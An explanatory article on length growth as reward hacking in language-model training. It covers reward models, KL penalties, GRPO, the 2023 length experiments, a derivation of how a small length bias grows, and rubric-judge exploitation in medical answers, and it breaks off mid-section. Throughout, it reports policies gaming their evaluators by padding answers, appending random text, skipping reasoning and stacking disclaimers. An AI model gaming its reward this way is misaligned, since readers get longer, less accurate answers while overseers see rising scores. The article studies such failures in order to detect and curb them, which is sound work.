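# Length growth as reward hacking under a single reward model, and training with two evaluators

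## Reward models, policy training and what counts as length hacking

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, an evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. When no program can check an answer, as with advice, stories or summaries, the score often comes from a *reward model*, a second neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In a common failure of this training, the scores keep rising and the answers keep getting longer, but the answers do no better with outside readers or on benchmarks, and sometimes do worse. One proposed remedy is to score every answer with two different evaluators in parallel.

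The *policy* is the language model being trained, and the *training reward* is the score that training tries to increase. A *held-out evaluator* is a judge, benchmark or human panel that measures quality but doesn't contribute to that reward. *Reward hacking* means raising the training reward by exploiting flaws in the evaluator that produces it, without doing the task better. In *length hacking*, the flaw is a bias toward longer answers.

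### Fitting a reward model to preferences

The raw material is human comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and then broke each ranking into pairs. A reward model r reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number. The usual link between those numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, write it as

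P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the answer the person preferred, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

averaged over all the pairs. A one-point lead for the preferred answer costs 0.31, a tie costs 0.69, and a one-point lead for the wrong answer costs 1.31.

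The formula uses only differences between scores, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that their contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. The loss also doesn't depend on *why* the preferred answer won. If longer answers win more often in the data, a reward model can lower its loss by adding a little to the score for each extra sentence, whether or not the contractors cared about length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) defines length bias as a tendency of reward models to favour longer responses because of spurious correlations in the training data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to prevent this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) by keeping the chosen and rejected answers comparable in length across the 66,000 pairs used to train its helpfulness reward model.

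Even a well-trained reward model often mispredicts human preferences, which leaves plenty of room for shortcuts of this kind. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

### Training the policy on the scores

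The policy could simply maximise r. In practice developers subtract a charge for drifting away from the model the policy started from, and maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to answer y, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the price. An answer that training has made ten times likelier costs 2.3β. This is the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, explain the reason for it: the reward model learned from answers that the starting model wrote, and it is accurate only in that neighbourhood. The charge falls on any departure, useful or not, and has no special rule for length. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic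 Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, object that it also holds back real improvement, so a developer who raises β to stop hacking pays for it elsewhere.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm Ouyang and colleagues used, raises the probability of answers that beat the prediction of a separately trained value network, and limits how far one update can move the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value network. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the group's own average takes over as the yardstick. Each answer's *advantage* is

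A = (its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

Take a made-up group of four answers, with scores from a reward model:

| Answer | Length | Score | Score − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 words | 1 | −3 | −1.00 |
| B | 150 words | 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| C | 210 words | 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| D | 400 words | 9 | +5 | +1.67 |

The mean is 4. The squared deviations (9, 1, 1 and 25) average 9, so the standard deviation is 3. The update makes every token of D more likely and every token of the other three less likely. This is the intended effect if D scored highest because it alone covered the whole question. But the update would be identical if D scored highest because it ran to 400 words, and it would then train the policy to write at length.

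If the scores are instead 4.01, 4.03, 4.03 and 4.09, the advantages are exactly the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. So a reward model that adds only a few hundredths of a point for length can still produce a full-strength update whenever the answers are otherwise equally good. Liu and colleagues make a related criticism, that the division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers score alike. Baldo and colleagues leave out the division, which would give advantages of −3, −1, −1 and +5 in the table. However, Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that questions the policy nearly always fails then count for less, although a rare success on one of them may be worth learning from.

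### Three curves read together

A training run shows length hacking when its reward and mean answer length rise while quality, as scored by a held-out evaluator, stays flat or falls. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the widening gap between a rising reward and a worsening independent measure a "scissor curve".

Sometimes the added length is obviously filler. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that wrote critiques and earned a "process" reward for their similarity to human critiques. Late in a long run, its responses became excessively long because it was repeating identical critiques. The process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

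Answer length alone can't show whether a model is hacking its reward or improving, so quality has to be measured too. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two chat models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO on the same reward model. They evaluated both on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark whose length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The 4B model's win rate fell from 40.1 to 33.9 while its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The 8B model's win rate rose from 50.2 to 53.5 while its answers grew from 778 to 1,670 tokens.

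The choice of held-out evaluator matters just as much. Li and colleagues scored Arena-Hard-Auto without any length correction, and the 4B model's score rose from 66.6 to 85.8. If a held-out evaluator, like the reward model, gives longer responses higher scores, length hacking will look like progress.

Without the length curve, the other two curves still reveal hacking, but they do not show which flaw is behind it. Baldo and colleagues trained a policy to write a counsellor's replies to patients, using a reward model built on psychologists' preferences. The policy's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37 while the reward kept rising. Meanwhile, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The replies were also long, but the repeated "Okay" and a habit of stacking questions probably lowered the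 score too, so even three curves that fit the pattern do not prove that the policy exploited only length.

A definition of length hacking has to include the training reward, because answers can grow without earning more of it. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to pick the better of two research ideas, with a reward for giving the right label in the right format. Near step 24,000, its responses became much longer and the reward dropped sharply. The responses then shrank to nine tokens and the reward recovered. The paper calls this short phase reward hacking because the model had skipped the reasoning altogether.

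The curves also need to be read over the whole run. Miao and colleagues describe how the policy usually really improves at first, then starts exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. Someone who compares only the first and last checkpoints may find a net gain and miss that quality has been falling since the middle of the run.

The test does not catch wasted length when quality also rises. The 8B model above passes, although most of the extra length in its first run did nothing to improve its answers. When Li and colleagues repeated the training with a reward that shrank as answers grew, the same model reached 55.8 on AlpacaEval with 765 tokens per answer.

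### When a program can check the answer

Length growth is viewed much more favorably in mathematics and programming, where a rule compares the result with a known solution or runs the code against tests. These *checkable* (or verifiable) rewards are now standard for such tasks, according to Baldo and colleagues, while learned reward models remain useful for open-ended ones. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO, mainly rewarding correct final answers but also format. Its responses lengthened steadily through training, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The added text included checks of earlier steps and attempts at other approaches, and padding alone could not have earned the accuracy reward.

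DeepSeek used rule-based rewards instead of neural reward models for reasoning because it had seen reward hacking with neural models in large-scale training. For the later R1 model, it used preference-based rewards on general prompts, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Liu and colleagues note that there is also less reason to use a KL penalty when rewards are checkable, because a rule does not become less accurate as the policy drifts.

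*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) also suggests that responses can grow longer where the task requires it. After its 27-billion-parameter model was trained on rule-based rewards, its responses grew most on reasoning items, where performance also improved greatly. They barely grew on chat items and became slightly shorter on safety items.

Even under a checkable reward, length growth is not necessarily benign. GRPO, as defined in *DeepSeekMath*, divides each answer's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore receives a penalty of −0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, and −0.0025 if it is 400. Liu and colleagues argue that this weaker per-token penalty on long wrong answers causes wrong answers to become longer over training. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) similarly reports that, with a simpler training method,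 a model that learned from both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one that learned from correct answers alone. This growth comes from the update rule rather than a fault in the evaluator, so it is not reward hacking in the sense used here, even though the length curve looks the same.

Inefficiency can also make responses longer. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO, its accuracy on the MATH500 problem set stayed at 92.1% while its average response grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens. Rewarding length does not bring better reasoning either. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an attempt to reward longer responses directly, in which responses grew substantially but benchmark accuracy stayed about the same.

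Some automatic scores do reward extra words. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a video, using a metric that ignored synonyms. Each extra emotion word gave the model another chance of a match and carried no penalty, so the model produced long lists. Length hacking therefore depends on whether extra words alone can raise the score. They often can with a learned reward model and usually cannot with a check on a single final answer, but a developer has to look at the particular rule.

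### Correlation, bias and a second evaluator

Longer answers to open questions can deserve their higher scores. An answer that covers all three parts of a question will normally be longer than one that covers only the first, and a sound evaluator should prefer it. So a correlation between length and score does not by itself show bias. Better evidence comes from padding an answer with restatements to see whether its score rises, or from comparing answers of equal length to see how much of the policy's improvement remains. Such tests are useful for interpreting claims like the one in *λ-GRPO* (2025) that much of the reward gain in training on human feedback comes from longer responses.

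The exploits a model can learn depend on what the evaluator checks. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) combined a check on the final answer to school mathematics problems with a bonus for diversity. The model learned to give the correct answer and then append random text to collect the bonus. This behavior did not appear when a reward model that scored the whole response replaced the check.

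That contrast is a reason to use more than one evaluator at once. In a *dual-evaluator setup*, two evaluators score every answer and a formula combines the two scores into one reward. The choice of formula matters a good deal. If only one evaluator over-rewards length, the error is an *evaluator-specific bias*, and padding raises only that evaluator's score. If both do, the bias is *shared*, and the second evaluator may do little more than repeat the first one's error. *Heterogeneous* evaluators, which differ in base model, training data or type, are of interest because they are more likely to make different errors. Once the second evaluator is part of the reward, it can no longer supply the held-out quality curve, so a third evaluator is needed for that.

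## Length as the main source of reward gains in the 2023 experiments

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that added length alone accounted for most of the gain in reward in two of its three settings. Several research groups had already noticed that answers grow longer when a policy trains against a reward model, but most had dismissed this as a quirk of PPO. The experiments used Llama-7B, a small model even then, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) still gives the correlation between reward and length as a recurring example of what reward models wrongly learn from preference data.

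### Reward gained at equal length

The three settings used preference data from different sources. WebGPT has about 19,600 comparisons in which people judged long answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from StackExchange's technical forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as better. In each of RLCD's 40,000 pairs of assistant replies, a model wrote both replies. It was told to be unhelpful in one of them, and that reply is labeled as worse without anyone judging the pair.

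For each setting, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on the pairs and ran PPO with a KL penalty. They checked quality on 500 prompts not used in training with AlpacaFarm, in which twelve simulated annotators, run on OpenAI models, choose between two answers. They warn that these annotators may themselves favour longer answers.

To separate the effect of length from other causes of reward gains, the researchers sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide. Within each bin they compared the average reward before and after PPO, then averaged those differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. If a policy only moves its answers from the 100-token bin to the higher-scoring 200-token bin, and the answers in each bin score the same as before, total reward rises but the gain at equal length is zero.

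| Setting | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO | Total reward gain | Share gained at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is probably too low. PPO lengthened the answers so much that few length bins held answers from both before and after training, and Stack had the same problem. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the two sets of answers closer together. The share of the reward gain that remained at equal length was then 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD, so length still accounted for more than 80% of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. Stack's share is higher partly because its answers started near the length limit and had little room to grow. Technical questions may also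 have given the reward model something other than length to learn.

Some of the sample answers show what the extra tokens contain. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained model wrote a long paragraph about discomfort, safety and medical conditions, and concluded that it was "mostly a matter of choice and comfort". But training also improved some answers. The starting model answered that a magnet could separate paper cups from plastic cups, while the trained model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails.

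### A reward that measured only length

If length does so much of the work, a reward that measures nothing else should do nearly as well. Singhal and colleagues tried this by replacing the reward model with

reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

With WebGPT's target of 156 tokens, an answer of exactly that length scores 1, and an answer half as long scores 0.5. Another way to get longer answers, which took much less compute, was to sample eight from the starting model and keep the longest. The table gives each method's average answer length and its win rate against the starting model.

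| Setting | PPO with the reward model | PPO with the length reward | Longest of eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230 tokens) | 56% (118 tokens) | 48% (141 tokens) |
| Stack | 58% (257 tokens) | 59% (252 tokens) | 57% (249 tokens) |
| RLCD | 63% (94 tokens) | 64% (98 tokens) | 52% (117 tokens) |

On this test the length reward did about as well as the learned one in every setting. Length alone didn't determine the simulated judges' preferences, or the longest of eight samples would have beaten the length-only policy on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty improved the length-only policy's answers. Repetitive filler is unlikely under the starting model, so the penalty discourages it, and the policy lengthens its answers with description instead. When they removed the penalty, the length-only policy wrote longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, but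 its win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

In direct comparisons with standard PPO, the length-only policy won 48% of the time on WebGPT and RLCD but only 43% on Stack. On Stack, the standard PPO policy evidently learned something useful from the reward model that didn't show up in the comparison with the starting model. Still, a developer who sees only a 58% win rate over the starting model can't tell whether the policy has learned anything from the reward model except to write more.

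### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to PPO: tripling the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards, penalizing length, and leaving the longest answers out of the updates. Every run that worked still produced longer answers than the starting model and earned less reward than standard PPO. The length penalty worked only on RLCD, and leaving out long answers worked only on WebGPT; in the other settings, the reward never rose with these two changes.

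Shortening answers lowered the win rate much more on RLCD than on WebGPT. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128, and the resulting policy still won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. On RLCD, the same change cut the average only from 94 tokens to 82, and the win rate was 41%. The stronger KL penalty didn't shorten RLCD answers at all.

They then changed the preference data. In one version they discarded pairs until, for each size of length difference, the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. In another they added pairs that rank a rejected answer to the question above a preferred answer to a different question, to train the reward model to reward relevance. Each cell below gives the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, then the correlation between length and score among eight answers to the same prompt.

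| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Length-balanced pairs | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Original plus mismatched pairs | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing the lengths removed the correlation and reduced accuracy to 52.6%, close to chance, so the reward model had learned very little apart from length. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation, so a surplus of long winners in the data can't be the whole explanation. The most encouraging result came from Stack, where the policy trained on the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model and still won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO.

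A better reward model didn't reliably give a better policy. In the table, the mismatched pairs look like the better fix, since they roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT without reducing accuracy. But on RLCD, the policy trained with the mismatched-pair reward model wrote 112 tokens on average, more than under standard PPO, and won only 44% of the time.

Singhal and colleagues also tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair over five passes through the data. On WebGPT, confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, so the reward model never learned to distinguish most preferred answers from rejected ones. They see the length bias as a result of this, because a reward model that gets no clear signal from most pairs learns whatever easy pattern remains. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate.

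More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias. *Beyond Reward Hacking* explains that extra pairs reduce random error, but if longer answers win for reasons unrelated to quality, every new batch has the same bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same distinction for human raters, whose independent mistakes average out while the biases they share end up in the reward model.

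### How a slight preference becomes a large shift

All three datasets lean only slightly toward longer answers, which makes the size of the growth puzzling. Much of the explanation is in the objective that the policy maximises, the average reward minus the KL penalty. This has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best policy is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. For any policy π, the objective equals

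β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

where KL(π ‖ π\*) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between that policy and π\*. The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π\* are identical, so no other policy does as well.

Training therefore reweights the answers that the starting model could already give. If two answers were equally likely at the start and one scores d points higher, the higher-scoring answer ends up exp(d/β) times as likely as the other.

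Now suppose the reward is

r = q + bL

where q is the quality of the answer, L is its length in tokens, and b is the number of points the reward model adds per token for no good reason. Suppose too that q and L are independent in the starting model's answers and that both follow a normal distribution. The weight exp(r/β) splits into exp(q/β) times exp(bL/β), so training shifts quality and length separately. If length starts with mean m and variance s², its new distribution is proportional to

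exp( −(L − m)² / 2s² ) · exp( bL/β )

Completing the square turns this into

exp( −(L − m − bs²/β)² / 2s² )

times a constant. This is the same bell curve moved to the right by bs²/β. The calculation for quality is identical, with 1 in place of b. So:

- mean length rises by b · Var(L) / β
- mean quality rises by Var(q) / β

Take b = 0.002 points per token, a standard deviation of 60 tokens for length and 0.08 points for quality, and β = 0.1. Then:

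- length rises by 0.002 × 3,600 / 0.1 = 72 tokens
- quality rises by 0.0064 / 0.1 = 0.064 points
- reward rises by 0.064 + 0.002 × 72 = 0.208 points

Length accounts for 0.144 of the 0.208 gain in reward, or 69%, leaving 0.064 from other sources. If each extra token also reduces an answer's value to readers by 0.001 points, the 72 extra tokens remove 0.072, and the true change is 0.064 − 0.072 = −0.008. In that case, reward rises during training while the answers get slightly worse.

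A b of 0.002 is enough to produce 72 tokens of growth, but it would be hard to spot in the preference data. If two answers are equally good and one is 60 tokens longer, the reward model scores the longer one 0.12 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to people choosing the longer answer 53% of the time.

The spread in length of the starting model's answers affects the growth even more than b does, because it is squared. If the standard deviation were 30 tokens instead of 60, the growth would be 18 tokens.

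A stronger KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. Doubling β to 0.2 halves both shifts, to 36 tokens and 0.032 points of quality, but readers still lose 0.004 points overall, and length accounts for 69% of the reward gain. Singhal and colleagues found roughly the same pattern when they tripled the penalty. The total gain on WebGPT fell from 0.82 to 0.20, but most of the remaining gain came from length.

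In this model, length's share of the gain equals the square of the correlation between length and reward in the starting answers. In the example, the correlation is 0.83, so length's share is 0.83², or 0.69. As a rough check against the real experiments, the correlations for WebGPT, Stack and RLCD were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, so the formula predicts that length supplies 52%, 30% and 45% of the gain. The measured shares were 98%, 47% and 73%. The formula ranks the three datasets correctly, but the real policies relied on length far more than it predicts. One likely reason is that PPO only approximates the best policy and finds some improvements more easily than others. A policy can raise its reward on every prompt by writing more, but it has to find better content question by question.

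### What the formula leaves out

The normal distributions are mostly a convenience. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a version without them. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, but the result covers any bounded feature of an answer. The feature's average changes by its covariance with exp(r/β) in the starting model's answers, divided by Z. When training is gentle, this is close to the feature's covariance with the reward, divided by β. For length in the example above, that gives bs²/β again. Under heavy training, the change can reverse direction because a few answers with extremely high scores dominate the average.

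The assumption that quality and length are independent is stronger, and often false. If the reward model has no length bias but better answers tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, length still grows by 0.5 × 60 × 0.08 / 0.1 = 24 tokens. This growth is desirable because it comes from better answers. In a real run, it is mixed with growth caused by length bias.

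The example also assumes that each extra token's value is constant, both to the reward model and to readers. But readers may welcome the first fifty extra tokens and find the next two hundred a nuisance. Under this assumption, true value changes in a straight line during training, so the formula can't reproduce the common pattern that Miao and colleagues describe, in which the policy improves at first and gets worse later.

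The scale of the reward also matters. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. GRPO does something similar when it divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the reward has a standard deviation of about 0.144, so the division multiplies it by about seven and raises the predicted growth from 72 tokens to about 500. That would be more than eight standard deviations above the starting average length, and there is no reason to believe that b would still be 0.002 at that length.

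Finally, the formula includes only one flaw, but a real reward model has many. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. When they trained it without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. So even if a developer reduces b to zero, as later work on reward models tries to do, the policy may start to exploit some other feature that raises the reward.

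### When training makes answers shorter

The formula also allows b to be negative. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on judgements of harmlessness instead of helpfulness, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. PPO on that reward model did not lengthen the answers. This isn't surprising, because refusals are short and usually harmless.

*Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (Gulhane and Indurthi, 2025) reports a case from the video-call company Zoom in which answers got steadily shorter during training while the accuracy reward rose. Gulhane and Indurthi trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads both images and text, on about 21,000 questions. A rule could check the answers to roughly three-quarters of them, and a reward model scored the rest.

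They don't explain why, but a check on the final answer doesn't reward explanation, so a short correct response earns as much as a long one. If the longer attempts at a question were wrong more often, the covariance between length and reward would be negative and the average length would fall. Rule-based checks don't always shorten responses, since those of DeepSeek-R1-Zero grew. Reward models don't all behave like the harmlessness one either. Gulhane and Indurthi found that theirs tended to rank verbose explanations above correct ones. Even written rubrics, which spell out what an answer should contain, can lengthen answers. Whether answers grow or shrink depends on how length correlates with score under the particular evaluator.

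Gulhane and Indurthi call the shrinkage reward hacking through brevity, and say that the short answers were often incomplete. They stabilised the length by penalising any wrong answer shorter than the shortest correct answer in its group. If the shortest correct answer has 120 tokens, a wrong answer of 80 tokens loses reward for the missing 40, up to a cap, and a wrong answer of 200 tokens loses nothing.

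Their benchmark scores, however, make it doubtful that this was reward hacking. Without the penalty, the trained model averaged about 43% across five reasoning benchmarks, up from about 39% before training, so its quality improved while its answers got shorter. Adding the penalty raised the score on MathVerse, a set of visual mathematics problems, from 41.9% to 44.5%, but lowered the scores on three other benchmarks, and the average over all five stayed at 43.1%.

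## A model whose answers nearly tripled in length under rubric scoring

A language model with a rubric now often takes the place of the preference-trained reward model. The *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for each question, and the language model acts as a judge, deciding which of them an answer meets. Answers can still grow much longer under this scoring, even though it seems to remove the source of the length bias in the 2023 experiments. A judge with a list of required facts has no obvious reason to give points for length. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on rubric rewards, and the average length of its medical answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers when they saw the rubric, and the untrained model's answers when they didn't.

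### One judge for training, three for checking

The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection of machine-generated rubrics. For every criterion, the training judge returned a yes or a no, and the reward was

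reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all the criteria

So an answer that meets criteria worth 5 and 2 points but misses one worth 3 points scores 0.7.

In each domain they trained once with a weak judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong, more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak judge was too lenient, especially in science, where it wrongly passed 19.8% of all criteria, compared with 5.5% for the strong judge.

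The researchers measured those error rates against a panel of three models from different companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The panel had no part in training. All three models marked the same answers against the same rubrics, and the researchers computed a *panel reward* by requiring a unanimous verdict on each criterion. Any gap between training reward and panel reward must therefore come from the judges. Using models from three companies makes it less likely that one model family's quirks will be mistaken for quality.

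They also measured how much of the policy's apparent learning the panel rejected. Every 25 training steps, they picked out the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of the new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

If even one panel model accepts a credit, it doesn't count as exploitation, so the measure is conservative.

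With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the last checkpoint in both domains, while the panel reward levelled off. In medicine, the panel reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. The exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, about two-thirds of the newly earned medical credit was for criteria that every panel model marked as unmet. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

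With the strong judge, the two rewards rose together. The exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Answers also grew less:

| Domain | Growth with the weak judge | Growth with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |
| Science | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

The 5,778-character answers therefore come from the better of the two medical runs. A lenient judge probably encourages length because it gives credit for statements that almost meet a criterion, and a longer answer contains more of them. About a third of the wrongly credited criteria required two things when the answer supplied only one, and another fifth matched the answer only in general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same, so an exploit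 that works on one judge may well work on another.

To check the panel's reliability, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per domain. In medicine, the panel models scored 79.7 to 80.9 on an agreement measure that gives passes and fails equal weight, and the weak judge scored 76.3. The strong judge scored 80.2, within the panel's range, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct. Panel error is a less likely explanation for the rejected credits in the weak-judge runs, where the exploitation rate rose steeply during training.

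A separate benchmark, HealthBench, also supports the panel's account of the weak-judge run. GPT-4.1 graded medical conversations against criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper describes this as losing a quarter of the gain, but its scores give about a fifth. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. The researchers trained each combination of judge and domain only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

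Running the panel at every checkpoint is expensive, so they also tested a warning sign that doesn't need it. They let the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In both runs with a weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, though nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop.

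### Criteria for presence and criteria for absence

Better marking did not settle whether the answers had improved. For the strong-judge medical run, the three panel models compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

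| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These ratings depend partly on length, because the instructions asked for a conciseness score and told the judges to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Some of the overall decline may reflect those instructions. It is harder for them to explain the drop in factual correctness or the rise in completeness. The rise in completeness suggests that some of the added text was substantive.

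Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an explanation in the rubrics. A *presence-based* criterion gives credit when the answer contains something, such as three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor. An *absence-based* criterion gives credit when the answer does not contain something, such as false statements or invented eligibility rules. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts into these types. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble.

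During training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

The researchers then compared answers to the same question at eight checkpoints, so that differences in question difficulty would not distort the result. Longer answers met more presence-based criteria, with a correlation of 0.53, but the correlation for absence-based criteria was about zero. Answers that met more presence-based criteria also made more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false stayed the same. This suggests that longer answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

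Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these links are correlational. They didn't change the balance of criteria and retrain, so they can't show that it caused the growth. Length and criteria met would also correlate if the longer answers were really more complete. Together with the ratings, the evidence fits a reward that favored completeness and barely penalized the burden it put on the reader, which is a different flaw from a judge that gives points for length itself.

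The imbalance also affects the choice of held-out evaluator. On HealthBench prompts, the same policy's answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters and its benchmark score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, but the panel's overall rating, given without a rubric, fell slightly from 4.64 to 4.41. Presence-based criteria make up 76% of HealthBench's weight, so the benchmark partly rewards answers for including more content, as the training rubrics did.

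### Shorter answers that were hardly better

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested some of the possible causes by changing them and retraining. The main experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics from RubricHub, with three runs per setting. The researchers measured *coverage*, the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, and *appropriateness*, the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not supply the training reward, graded the answers on both measures.

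Ordinary rubric training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Average length grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. One trained policy replied to "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, including one against burying the referral in a wordy reply.

To test whether length was to blame, the researchers halved the maximum response length and trained again. Answers shrank by 42%, but appropriateness reached only 27.1. They conclude that length is "the vehicle, not the cause". This "length-matched" control is weaker than its name suggests, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. If most of the harm comes from exceeding about 5,000 characters, both versions would show it.

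The other runs help to narrow this down:

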